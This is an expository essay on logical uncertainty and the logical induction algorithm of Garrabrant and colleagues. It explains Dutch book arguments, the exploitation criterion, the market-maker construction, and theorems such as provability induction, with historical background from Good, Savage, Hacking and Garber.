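# Logical Induction and Decision-Making: Can an Agent Learn Mathematical Facts and Act on Them Coherently?

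## Uncertainty about mathematics and why a decision-maker needs it

Logical uncertainty, which some recent authors call "computational uncertainty", is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, the definition of π is in principle enough to work out its 87,653rd decimal digit, but hardly anyone who knows the definition could name that digit without a computer. The subject lies between probability theory, which deals with degrees of belief, and decision theory, which deals with how an agent (anything that makes choices, such as a person, firm or program) should act on them.

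Logical induction is one way to quantify this kind of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises those probabilities as it computes. Whether an agent could act on these probabilities is a separate question. Garrabrant and colleagues list as one drawback that the algorithm makes no decisions, not even about which questions to spend time on.

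### Coins and known programs

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire, running a program that an onlooker knows. The onlooker may be unsure of the output because the input was set by a coin toss they did not see. They may also be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and they have not had time to do the same. The onlooker can learn how the coin landed only by observation, but can work out whether the digit is odd or even by thinking alone.

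Mathematicians hold beliefs of this second kind all the time, sometimes with numbers attached. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of a very large number N that nobody has tested for divisors. A reasonable first guess is that N is prime with probability 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. N is either prime or not, so nothing about it is random. Other beliefs have no number attached. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gap between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to believe more firmly in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. They ask how much more confident the bound entitled them to be.

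### Why the laws of probability leave no room for the digit

Ordinary probability theory copes with the coin and fails with the digit. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). The reason is simple: when A implies B, B can come true together with A or without it, so

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A),

and the last term cannot be negative. Now let A be "1+1=2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. Then B follows from the rules of arithmetic alone, so any statement at all implies it, "1+1=2" included. The law now requires P(1+1=2) ≤ P(B), and a reasoner who is certain that 1+1=2 must be equally certain of the digit. If the digit is something else, the same argument applied to "not B" forces P(B) down to 0. The laws permit nothing in between, and in particular they forbid the one in ten that nearly everybody would give.

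This problem does not affect the coin, because "implies" here means that the second statement holds in every possible case where the first does. The coin shows tails in some possible cases where 1+1=2, but π has the same digits in all of them.

Yuan calls a probability assignment coherent if it gives probability 1 to trivially true statements, gives equivalent statements the same probability, and satisfies P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). By a theorem that Yuan attributes to Haim Gaifman, an assignment that gives a set of axioms probability 1 is coherent exactly when it corresponds to a probability distribution over the models of those axioms, the mathematical structures in which they hold. A provable statement is true in every model, so it gets probability 1. Only statements that the axioms neither prove nor disprove can get a probability between 0 and 1. In Peano arithmetic, the standard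 axioms for the whole numbers, one such statement is that the axioms are consistent. The axioms do settle each digit of π, so a coherent assignment leaves no uncertainty about it.

Philosophers use the term logical omniscience for the resulting assumption that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A Bayesian represents belief by probabilities and revises them by conditioning on what she learns. Shalizi (2021), in *Bayesianism in Math*, points out that a logically omniscient Bayesian would never need a proof and could not learn anything from one. Conditioning on B replaces P(A) with P(A and B)/P(B), which equals P(A) if B is a theorem with probability 1. The assumption also sets an uneven standard of rationality. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, found it absurd that not knowing the least prime above one million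 should count as irrational when not knowing the number of volumes in the Library of Congress does not.

### The Dutch book and what its bookmaker knows

The usual case for accepting these laws anyway is the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed around the 1930s. The argument treats probabilities as prices, so an agent with P(A) = 0.6 will buy or sell, for 0.60, a share that pays 1 if A is true and 0 if not. Suppose an agent prices both "rain tomorrow" and "no rain tomorrow" at 0.60. A bookmaker sells it one share of each for a total of 1.20. Exactly one share pays out, so the agent loses 0.20 in every possible state of the world. By the definition Garber uses, an agent's beliefs are coherent when no series of bets at its own prices guarantees it a loss, and beliefs that are coherent in this sense must obey the laws of probability.

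The bookmaker in the story knows exactly what the agent knows. She profits only because the agent's two prices are inconsistent, so the loss shows a flaw in the agent's reasoning rather than a lack of information.

The same argument can be applied to the digit. Suppose an agent prices "the 87,653rd digit is a 7" at 0.10. If the digit is a 7, a bookmaker can buy the share for 0.10 and collect 1. If it is not, she can sell the share for 0.10 and pay nothing. Either way the agent loses in every possible state of the world, so it is incoherent by the definition. But the bookmaker has to know the digit to choose the right side of the bet. The classical argument assumes that she knows no more than the bettor. With logical facts, a violation of that assumption goes unnoticed because the definition treats those facts as known to everyone. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells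 with observing that the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks.

Corfield (2001), in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, concludes that people who know more than you will beat you at betting, whether the bet concerns mathematics, physics or the date of the next general election, and that nobody would call you irrational for losing a bet on the election date to the prime minister. Corfield also describes a case in which coherence requires a plainly bad choice. If you could bet that the trillionth digit of π is between 0 and 8, or bet at the same odds that it is 9, any sensible person would take the first bet, but coherence requires the second if the digit happens to be 9.

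A weaker requirement can keep what was attractive in the argument. Logical induction requires that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profit at limited risk. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) propose measuring how incoherent an agent is instead of forbidding incoherence.

### From Good to Garber

The people who first described this difficulty were mostly thinking about action. Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, treated probability as the logic of degrees of belief. He begins the preface with someone deciding what to do, and says that a rational decision depends on how much the possible consequences matter and how strongly one believes that each will occur. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Good with recognizing in the same book that full coherence requires logical omniscience, and with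 an early proposal for a weaker form of coherence that a limited reasoner could meet.

Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms did much to make expected utility the standard theory of choice, but in 1967 he raised this difficulty against his own theory. A person who must risk money on a remote digit of π can comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wanted to extend the theory to account for the cost of thinking. Seidenfeld and colleagues restated his challenge as the question of how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn just by thinking or computing.

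Ian Hacking replied in the same year with *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), in which he loosened what counts as possible, so that a person may give some probability to any statement she does not know to be false. He meant "know" strictly. Someone can know p, know that p implies q, and know that the inference to q is valid, yet still not know q because she has never put these together. This allows doubt about the digit, but it also permits a great deal of carelessness, such as betting on a sum she could check with one keystroke. According to Corfield, Hacking relied on the principle of maximizing expected utility to correct that fault, since free information can only help. Corfield likes this division of labour because logical omniscience makes the agent reason without end but doesn't require it to look at its socks before betting on their colour.

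Garber came to the problem from the philosophy of science. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravitation by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. Clark Glymour had objected that a Bayesian cannot make sense of this, because if the evidence e is already certain, then P(e) = 1, and conditioning on it does not change the probability of the hypothesis h. Garber answered that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that h implies e, a logical fact that a logically omniscient Einstein would already have known. He proposed working in a small, problem-specific language in which "h implies e" is a single unanalysed sentence. Coherence then does not fix the sentence's probability, and the scientist can condition on it. In his worked example h has probability 0.4, "h implies e" has probability 0.4,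 and the two together have probability 0.3, so learning the implication raises the probability of h to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Garber proved that suitable probabilities exist and left it to historians to determine whether any real scientist had them. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no solution of this type can work. Even if Howson is wrong, the construction gives no reason for the joint probability to be 0.3 rather than 0.1, in which case the same discovery would have lowered the probability of h to 0.25.

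### Choosing between a digit and a sure thing

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) illustrates the practical problem with a choice between two options. One pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. Under orthodox theory, the agent should compute the digit and take the first option if it is 1 and the second if it is 0. That computation is almost certainly infeasible. If nobody with realistic resources can predict such digits better than chance, it is sensible to value the first option at 0.5 and take the 0.6. Orthodox theory can justify this reasoning for a coin flip but not for the digit.

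The same example illustrates Savage's point about cost. Someone who gives the digit an even chance of being 1 can expect that, if she learns the digit, she will get 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half, an average of 0.8. That is 0.2 more than she can expect without knowing it, so she should pay at most 0.2 for the computation. She needs a probability for the digit to calculate this.

More ordinary decisions also involve uncertainty about mathematics, such as planning a delivery route through many cities or trusting a cipher whose safety depends on an unproved mathematical claim. Oesterheld and colleagues hold that no theory could specify the odds at which to bet on one particular conjecture, but that a theory can require an agent facing a long run of such decisions to learn to make them well. For example, an agent betting on remote digits of π must come to treat them as even chances but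 need not start out that way.

A few standard terms from decision theory are necessary from here on. *Expected utility* is the average value of an option, with each possible state of the world weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) · U(a, s),

where s runs over the states and U(a, s) measures how much the agent values the result of doing a in state s. For the digit this is ½·1 + ½·0 = 0.5. *Conditional expected utility* weights each state by its probability given that the agent takes the action, so P(s | a) replaces P(s). The two come apart when an action is evidence about the state of the world.

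*Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the classic case of this. An agent may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

*Evidential decision theory* recommends the action with the highest expected utility, conditional on taking that action. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the theory recommends taking one box. *Causal decision theory* considers only what the action causes. The contents of the closed box are already fixed, so taking both boxes adds $1,000 however likely the closed box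 is to be full, and the theory recommends taking both.

Suppose the agent is a program and the predictor works by running a copy of it. The agent's choice and the prediction are then both outputs of a known computation, as the digit of π was. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an offer in which one option pays ½ for certain and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure ½, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knew it would take the sure ½, it would know that the other option pays 1 and switch to it, but if it knew it would switch, it would know that the other option pays 0 and take the ½ instead. An agent therefore cannot know all the logical facts about this offer and also choose the best option, so it must remain somewhat uncertain about its own output.

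An account of choice under logical uncertainty therefore has to explain what it means to learn a logical fact, since conditioning on a theorem is supposed to leave an agent's probabilities unchanged. It also has to show whether the probabilities produced by such learning can guide a choice, even when the choice is itself one of the logical facts being learned. Because the argument for these probabilities is that they are hard to exploit, there is also the question of whether an agent that no efficient bettor can bankrupt is thereby rational about mathematics, or only protected against one way of losing.

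## The exploitation criterion and the algorithm that meets it

The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient bettor can make unlimited profit at limited risk, so "exploitation criterion" is a more descriptive name. An exact definition has to specify who settles the bets, what a bettor may do, and how much a bet is worth when the statement it depends on has not yet been proved.

### Proofs, worlds and prices

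A *deductive process* settles the bets. It is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …, where Dₙ contains everything proved by day n. In the standard example, Dₙ is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest picturing a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database.

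A *world* is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence in the language. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not", so that "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true. This is a weak test. On an early day, a plausible world may make both "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" and "the 87,653rd digit of π is an 8" true, because it takes some arithmetic to see that they conflict. That world stays plausible until the deductive process proves that the digit cannot be both. The advantage of such a weak test is that a program can carry it out, since checking finitely many sentences against Dₙ takes only a truth table. Checking a world against every consequence of the axioms would require logical omniscience.

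On each day n, every sentence φ has a *price* Pₙ(φ), a rational number from 0 to 1. As in the Dutch book argument, the price is both the reasoner's probability for φ and the amount at which she must buy or sell a share that pays 1 (say, a dollar) if φ is true. A program must be able to compute the sequence of prices. In the algorithm below, only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on any given day, so each day's beliefs fit in a finite list. Garrabrant and colleagues want such a list because it separates what a reasoner already believes from what she could work out. Their example is the sentence "1+1+…+1 is even" with a long row of ones, which most people would have to count before they could tell whether the sentence is true.

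### Traders and exploitation

A *trading strategy* for day n names finitely many sentences and gives, for each one, the number of shares to buy. A negative number means selling. The number need not be fixed in advance, since it can be any function of the prices up to and including day n that is continuous and that one can build from a few simple operations, such as adding, multiplying and taking the larger of two quantities. If the strategy buys ξ₁ shares of φ₁, ξ₂ shares of φ₂ and so on, the whole trade is

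T = ξ₁·(φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ·(φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)),

where each bracket is what a share turns out to be worth minus what it cost. For example, if φ costs 0.40 and ψ costs 0.30, a trader who buys three shares of φ and sells two of ψ pays 1.20 and receives 0.60.

"Continuous" means that a small enough change in the prices changes the order only slightly. The order may fall steeply as the price rises, but it may not jump. For example, a strategy may not buy a full share at every price below 0.50 and nothing at 0.50. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret this as meaning that the trader can see the prices only to finite precision.

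A *trader* is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. It is efficient if some program can write out the strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or 10n³, so the program can run longer on later days. The limit is polynomial for convenience, and a stricter one would produce a faster but less capable inductor.

It remains to define winning. After n days, one can add up all of a trader's trades and ask what the total is worth in a given world W, counting a share as 1 if W makes its sentence true and as 0 otherwise. The trader *exploits* the prices if the set of all these values,

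{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day and W is any world plausible on day n },

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The lower bound means that there is some sum the trader never stands to lose more than, on any day, in any world that the proofs so far have left open. Having no upper bound means that, for any sum one cares to name, there comes a day when at least one plausible world values the holdings above it.

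Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 0.50 forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process proves the sentence on day 20. By day 19 the trader has spent 9.50, all of which it loses in a world where the sentence is false. From day 20 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so each share the trader already holds is worth 1 and each new one adds a gain of 0.50. The trader never risks losing more than 9.50, and its gains grow without limit.

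A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten of ψ at 0.30, for a total of 5. Once the deductive process has listed "φ or ψ", at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are together worth at least 10.

The exploitation criterion can now be stated in full. A computable sequence of prices satisfies it, relative to a deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits those prices. Any such sequence is a *logical inductor* over that deductive process. In a set of 2016 slides, Garrabrant and colleagues compress the condition to one line. For every efficient trader T,

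if the lowest plausible worth of T is above −∞, then the highest plausible worth of T is below +∞.

The exploitation criterion is much weaker than the requirement in the classical Dutch book argument. It allows an efficient trader with the 87,653rd digit of π written into its program to profit from it, like the bookmaker who knew the digit, but it rules out selling that trader the same underpriced share every day forever.

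Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, argue informally that this weak requirement has strong consequences. If an efficient method can spot a pattern in logic and the prices never come to reflect it, a trader can use the method to exploit them. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its prices must come to reflect every such pattern.

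### Buying at 40 cents and selling at 60

A simple trading strategy illustrates the criterion and shows why the price of every sentence converges. Suppose the price of a sentence φ falls below 0.40 infinitely often and rises above 0.60 infinitely often. A trader can buy one share when the price is below 0.40, sell it when the price is above 0.60, and repeat. Each cycle earns at least 0.20, so after 50 cycles the trader has made at least 10. It never risks more than 0.40, which is the most it could lose if it were holding a share and φ were false. This strategy exploits the market because its gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A market that meets the criterion can't be exploited, so its prices can't keep swinging this way.

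As described, though, the trader breaks the rules, because its order jumps from nothing to a full share when the price crosses 0.40. Garrabrant and colleagues repair this by letting it trade in fractions. Let p be today's price and H the fraction of a share that the trader held yesterday. Its order for today is

(1 − H)·B(p) − H·S(p).

B(p) is 0 when the price is 0.45 or more, rises steadily as the price falls, and reaches 1 at 0.40. S(p) is 0 when the price is 0.55 or less and rises to 1 at 0.60. Suppose the trader starts with nothing. If the price is 0.42, B is 0.6, and the trader buys 0.6 of a share for 0.252. The next day the price is 0.38, so it buys the remaining 0.4 for 0.152. Later the price reaches 0.57, S is 0.4, and the trader sells 0.4 of a share for 0.228. At 0.61 it sells the rest for 0.366. It has paid 0.404 and received 0.594, a profit of 0.19.

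This always works because the trader buys only below 0.45 and sells only above 0.55, so every unit of trading volume gains it at least 0.05 relative to trading at 0.50. After a total volume of V, the trader has at least 0.05·V − 0.50 in cash. A dip below 0.40 always brings its holding up to a full share and a rise above 0.60 always reduces it to zero, so V grows without limit as long as the swings continue.

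The factors 1 − H and H keep the holding between zero and one share, and the argument fails without such a cap. An uncapped trader facing the same prices could buy 10 shares on the first dip, 100 on the second and 1,000 on the third. It would make 2 on the first batch and 20 on the second. But if φ is false, its position is worth −4 while it holds the first batch, 2 − 40 = −38 during the second, and 22 − 400 = −378 during the third. Its possible losses are unbounded, so it doesn't exploit the prices, even though it makes money on every batch.

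The same argument works for any two price levels, not just 0.40 and 0.60. If a price fails to converge, it must cross some pair of levels in both directions infinitely often, and a trader with that pair built in is just as efficient. Nobody has to know which pair it is, because the criterion covers every efficient trader. So a logical inductor's price for any sentence φ approaches a limit, which Garrabrant and colleagues write as P∞(φ).

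### Building prices that no efficient trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that computable prices meeting the criterion exist for every deductive process by describing a program that produces them. The program simulates an economy of traders and sets each day's prices by working out in advance what those traders will do.

The algorithm begins with a list of all efficient traders. There is no general way to tell whether a program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial and stops the program after the number of steps its polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, the trader does nothing that day. The resulting list contains every efficient trader and no others.

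The *budgeter* takes a trader from this list and a budget b, and cuts back the trader's orders so that it cannot lose more than b in any plausible world. Suppose the budget is 10 and there is a plausible world in which the trader is already down by 7. It has 3 left in that world. If today's order would lose 6 there, the budgeter halves the whole order. In general it multiplies the order by

1 / max(1, today's loss ÷ money left),

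using whichever plausible world gives the smallest result, and it shuts the trader down if past losses have already reached b. There are infinitely many worlds, but they differ in ways that matter only on the finitely many sentences traded so far, so a program can check them all. A trader whose possible losses never reach b goes on trading exactly as before. This means that if a trader exploits the prices, it still does so under some large enough budget. Past winnings count as money left, so traders that have done well can place larger orders and those that have done badly drop out.

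Next, the *trading firm* combines all these traders into one. Nobody knows in advance which budget a trader needs, so the firm includes every trader k under every budget b, with weight 2^(−k−b). Trader 3 with a budget of 4, for example, has a weight of 1/128. The weights add up to 1. A trader with budget b can lose at most b, so the firm can lose at most the sum of b·2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is 2. If any trader in the firm has unlimited gains, so does the firm, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited amount is still unlimited. So if any efficient trader exploits the prices, the firm does too.

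The firm can compute each day's order in finitely many steps, even though this mixture looks infinite. Trader k joins only on day k, and missing the earlier days reduces its profit by at most a fixed amount. Budgets too large to restrict a trader that day all lead to the same order, so the firm can group them.

The last part of the program is the *market maker*. It takes the firm's strategy for day n and searches for prices at which the resulting trade gains the firm at most 2^(−n), whichever sentences turn out to be true. The firm can then gain at most ½ on the first day, ¼ on the second, and so on, so its total gain always stays below 1. The firm therefore doesn't exploit the prices, and by the argument about the firm, neither does any efficient trader.

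Why should such prices exist? With a single sentence, the reason is easy to see. Suppose the firm consists of two traders. One, with weight ½, buys 0.8 − p shares at price p, and the other, with weight ¼, buys 0.2 − p. Together they buy

½(0.8 − p) + ¼(0.2 − p) = 0.45 − 0.75p,

which is zero at p = 0.60. At that price the first trader buys a tenth of a share and the second sells a tenth, so they trade with each other and take nothing from the market maker. In general, if the firm wants to buy at a low price and sell at a high one, and its order changes continuously with the price, there must be a price in between at which it does neither. If it wants to buy even at a price of 1, the market maker can set the price to 1, since nobody makes money by paying 1 for a share that is worth at most 1. A price of 0 deals in the same way with a firm that always wants to sell.

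The orders for different sentences can depend on each other's prices, so the market maker has to find all the prices together. Consider a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, stopping at 0 and 1. For k sentences, this rule is a continuous map from a k-dimensional cube to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves at least one point unchanged. At that point, for each sentence, the firm places no order, buys at 1, or sells at 0, so it cannot gain in any world. The theorem doesn't show where the point is, and its coordinates may be irrational. But the firm's gain is also continuous in the prices, so some nearby rational prices keep the gain below 2^(−n), and the program finds them by trying one list of rational prices after another.

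This step would fail if a trader's order jumped as the price changed. Suppose a trader buys one share at any price below 0.50 and sells one share at any price of 0.50 or above. At 0.49 it gains 0.51 if the sentence is true, and at 0.50 it gains 0.50 if the sentence is false. No price keeps its possible gain small. If its order falls smoothly from one share bought at 0.49 to one share sold at 0.51, it makes no trade at 0.50. Continuity also allows a stable price on a sentence that mentions its own price.

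Proofs affect the market maker's prices only through the budgeter and through traders whose programs search for proofs themselves. When the deductive process lists "1+1=2", every world in which the sentence is false stops being plausible. Traders that have been selling the sentence now have guaranteed losses, which count against their budgets, and traders that have been buying it have guaranteed gains to spend.

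The finished program runs these parts in a loop. On day n, the firm uses the prices up to day n − 1 to produce its strategy, and the market maker then sets the prices for day n in response. The program is computable but far too slow to be practical, and Garrabrant and colleagues present it only as a proof that the criterion can be met.

### What the criterion guarantees

Several theorems hold for every logical inductor, however it computes its prices. They assume that the axioms are consistent and that the deductive process eventually excludes exactly the worlds that conflict with the axioms.

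*Limit coherence* is the theorem that the limiting prices P∞ form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms. If the axioms prove φ, then P∞(φ) = 1. If they refute φ, then P∞(φ) = 0. If they prove that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ). These properties hold because any lasting violation would give some trader the same sure profit every day. For instance, if the price of a proved theorem settled at 0.97, a trader would earn 0.03 on each share bought. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the proof to the standard Dutch book arguments, with traders as the bookmakers.

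The laws of probability, which rule out uncertainty about a digit of π, therefore hold only in the limit. On any given day, a claim about the digit may still have a price of 0.10. A coherent limit is not hard to get, and Garrabrant and colleagues point out that in 2012 Abram Demski had already described a computable method that achieves it. They regard the behaviour of the prices before the limit as the main attraction of logical induction.

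*Provability induction* is the property that Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as n grows whenever φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … is a sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write down, though not necessarily prove. If the program writes down refutable sentences instead, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 0. If the prices of the theorems did not approach 1, then for some ε > 0 they would fall below 1 − ε infinitely often. A trader could buy a theorem at such a price, wait for its proof, and then buy another, gaining at least ε infinitely often without ever risking more than 1.

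The sentence for day n may have no proof until long after day n. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. Running the program on a particular input n gives a proof for that n, but the run may take longer than the age of the universe. The sentence for each n is still short and easy to write, and for large enough n a logical inductor gives it a probability near 1 by day n, without waiting for the run to finish. For any computable function f, Garrabrant and colleagues construct theorems that are quick to write down but whose shortest proofs have at least f(n) characters, and the result covers these too.

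Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who had to check Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas slowly and rigorously. After enough of them had turned out right, he could reasonably trust the next one before checking it. The choice of the nth sentence on the nth day is arbitrary, because the even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences also form efficient sequences. The inductor must therefore eventually keep up with two sentences a day, and by similar arguments with n² of them by day n. But the theorem gives no bound on when this starts, and convergence may be extremely slow.

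Many sequences contain no pattern of this kind. A sequence of sentences, each of which the axioms either prove or refute, is *pseudorandom* with frequency p if no efficient way of selecting from it finds a part that is true more often or less often than p. In symbols, let w₁, w₂, … be numbers from 0 to 1 that add up to infinity, where wᵢ is the weight the selection gives to sentence i. An efficient program must be able to produce the rule for these weights, which may depend continuously on the prices so far. For every such selection,

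(the sum of wᵢ over the true sentences up to n) ÷ (the sum of all wᵢ up to n)

must approach p. The theorem is that Pₙ(φₙ) then approaches p as well. The reason is that if the price kept falling below p − ε, a trader could buy on those days, and since its purchases are themselves an efficient selection, a fraction p of its shares would pay out although it had paid less than p for them.

This is how an inductor comes to assign a one-in-ten probability to a remote digit of π being a 7, as nearly everybody would. Consider a sequence of digits whose positions grow as fast as the Ackermann function, which soon outgrows any tower of exponents. If no efficient method can predict which of them are 7s, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.10 along the sequence. Each individual price still ends at 0 or 1 once there is a proof of whether that digit is a 7. The theorem assumes that the digits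 are unpredictable in this way and doesn't prove it.

In some sequences of sentences, the share that is true never stabilizes. Suppose the first sentence states that some very remote digit of π is even, the next 10 all state that a second such digit is even, the next 100 that a third is, and so on. Each new block outweighs all the earlier ones, so the share of true sentences may swing forever. A sensible reasoner would still give each sentence probability ½. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger theorem that implies this result. It considers only selections spread thinly enough for one sentence to be settled before much weight falls on the next.

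*Non-dogmatism* means that P∞(φ) < 1 if the axioms do not prove φ, and P∞(φ) > 0 if they do not refute φ. If the price of an unrefuted φ fell to 0, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share at ½, one at ¼, one at ⅛ and so on. The trader would spend no more than 1 in total on an unlimited number of shares, each worth 1 in some world that always remains plausible. For example, if the axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, the limiting price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" lies strictly between 0 and 1.

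In this case the trader never collects anything, since neither φ nor its negation is ever proved. Its gains exist only in worlds that nobody can rule out. The definition of exploitation still counts these gains, and if it didn't, the criterion would not constrain the prices of undecidable sentences in this way. The result also applies only in the limit. One could set every price to 0 on day 23 and still have a logical inductor, because traders can make only a finite profit from a single bad day.

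Garrabrant and colleagues give a lower bound on probability that is higher for simpler sentences. There is a positive constant C such that every unrefuted φ has P∞(φ) ≥ C·2^(−κ(φ)), where κ(φ) is roughly the length of the shortest program that outputs φ. A related theorem covers infinite lists of axioms, such as those of set theory. If the axioms are consistent, the limiting probability that the first n all hold stays above some fixed positive number, however large n gets. This would fail if the inductor gave each axiom an independent chance of ½, because the chance that all of them hold would then be zero.

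### Traders and Solomonoff's experts

The preference for simple statements comes from an older theory. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method for predicting a sequence of observations, such as a string of 0s and 1s. It combines every computable hypothesis about the whole sequence, gives simpler ones more initial weight, and uses Bayes' theorem to shift weight towards those that predict well. The forecast is the weighted average of their predictions. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their work as following Solomonoff, and the trading firm, with its shrinking weights, resembles his mixture of hypotheses.

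The logical induction algorithm is computable and Solomonoff's method is not, though a time limit on the hypotheses would make his method computable too. A more interesting difference is that each of Solomonoff's experts must predict what will come next and is judged on the result, while a trader only has to look for mistakes in the prices, which all the traders, itself included, help to produce. If φ and "not φ" both cost 0.45, a trader can buy one of each for 0.90 and get a guaranteed payout of 1. This profit doesn't depend on whether φ is true or what φ is about. Another trader might compare φ only with "not not φ", buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other.

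A trader can specialize in a single relation between sentences. This suits mathematics, where it is often much easier to see that two statements are connected than to tell whether either is true. No program can be an expert on all of arithmetic, because none can answer every arithmetical question consistently with the Peano axioms. But many specialized traders can together push the prices towards a distribution that respects every relation the axioms prove.

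The limiting prices also predict at least as well as Solomonoff's mixture, up to a constant factor. To compare the two, add new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … that do not appear in the axioms, and read the price of "b₁ is true, b₂ is false, b₃ is true" as a forecast for the string 101. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P∞(σ) ≥ C·M(σ) for every finite string σ, where M(σ) is the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives to σ and C is a positive constant. No constant makes the reverse inequality true, because a logical inductor in the limit gives positive probability to the set of infinite strings that encode complete and consistent answers to the questions of arithmetic. Solomonoff's mixture gives this set zero probability, since otherwise a program with a supply of random bits would have some chance of writing out a complete set of answers, which is impossible.

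## What it means for an inductor to learn a logical fact

"Learning a logical fact" could describe several events in a logical inductor. The deductive process may prove a sentence, traders may move the sentence's price before any proof exists, or someone may condition the prices on the sentence by working out what the prices would be if the sentence were true. Bayesians use "updating" to mean only conditioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists conditioning as one of two core norms, alongside the requirement that degrees of belief be consistent with one another at any one time.

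### Proof, trading and conditioning

The slow program described earlier always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Suppose the sentence "the output on input 50 is 0" has a price of 0.30 on day 50, and the deductive process finishes running the program and proves the sentence on day 9,000. The exploitation criterion requires only that the price eventually approach 1, not that it take any particular value on day 9,000. A Bayesian who learned the same fact would set its probability to 1 and adjust every other belief in the same step.

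Long before day 9,000, trading can move the price for other reasons. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's prices come to reflect relations between sentences it cannot yet decide. For large n, the day-n prices of "the output on input n is 0", "… is 1" and "… is 2" add up to nearly 1, however long the program takes to run. If they were 0.50, 0.35 and 0.25, a trader could sell one share of each for a total of 1.10 and later pay out 1 on the true sentence, keeping 0.10 without having to know in advance which one it was. So when trading pushes one of the three prices up, the others have to come down. The same theorem covers more complicated patterns. If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the seven prices come to add up to about 3, even while nobody can tell which three are true.

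Prices cannot lag predictably either. Suppose that, for every n, the nth sentence in an efficiently computable sequence will trade at 0.80 or more at some point after day n. Then for large n, its price on day n is already close to or above 0.80. Otherwise a trader could keep buying such sentences on day n and reselling them at the later price.

This learning does not involve conditioning. Yuan contrasts it with the case of a reasoner who starts from Peano arithmetic and then comes to believe that it is consistent. Conditioning on this belief removes the models in which the axioms are inconsistent. Computing more digits of π also changes what we believe, but without removing any models, since the digits are the same in all of them.

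An inductor's prices can be used for conditioning too. Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional price of φ given ψ as the usual ratio,

Pₙ(φ | ψ) = Pₙ(φ and ψ) / Pₙ(ψ),

and set it to 1 if the top is not smaller than the bottom. They need this cap because an early price list may be badly inconsistent. If "φ and ψ" costs 0.12 on day 17 and ψ costs only 0.01, the bare ratio would be 1,200%.

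The price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ is the fair price of a conditional contract, a bet on φ that is called off if ψ is false. Suppose "φ and ψ" costs 0.12 and ψ costs 0.40, so the ratio is 0.30. A trader can buy one share of "φ and ψ" and sell 0.30 of a share of ψ at no net cost. If ψ is false, the trader neither gains nor loses. If ψ is true, the trader gains 0.70 when φ is true and loses 0.30 when φ is false, as if it had bought φ for 0.30. Any trader who could exploit the conditional prices could therefore exploit the ordinary prices with pairs of trades like this one.

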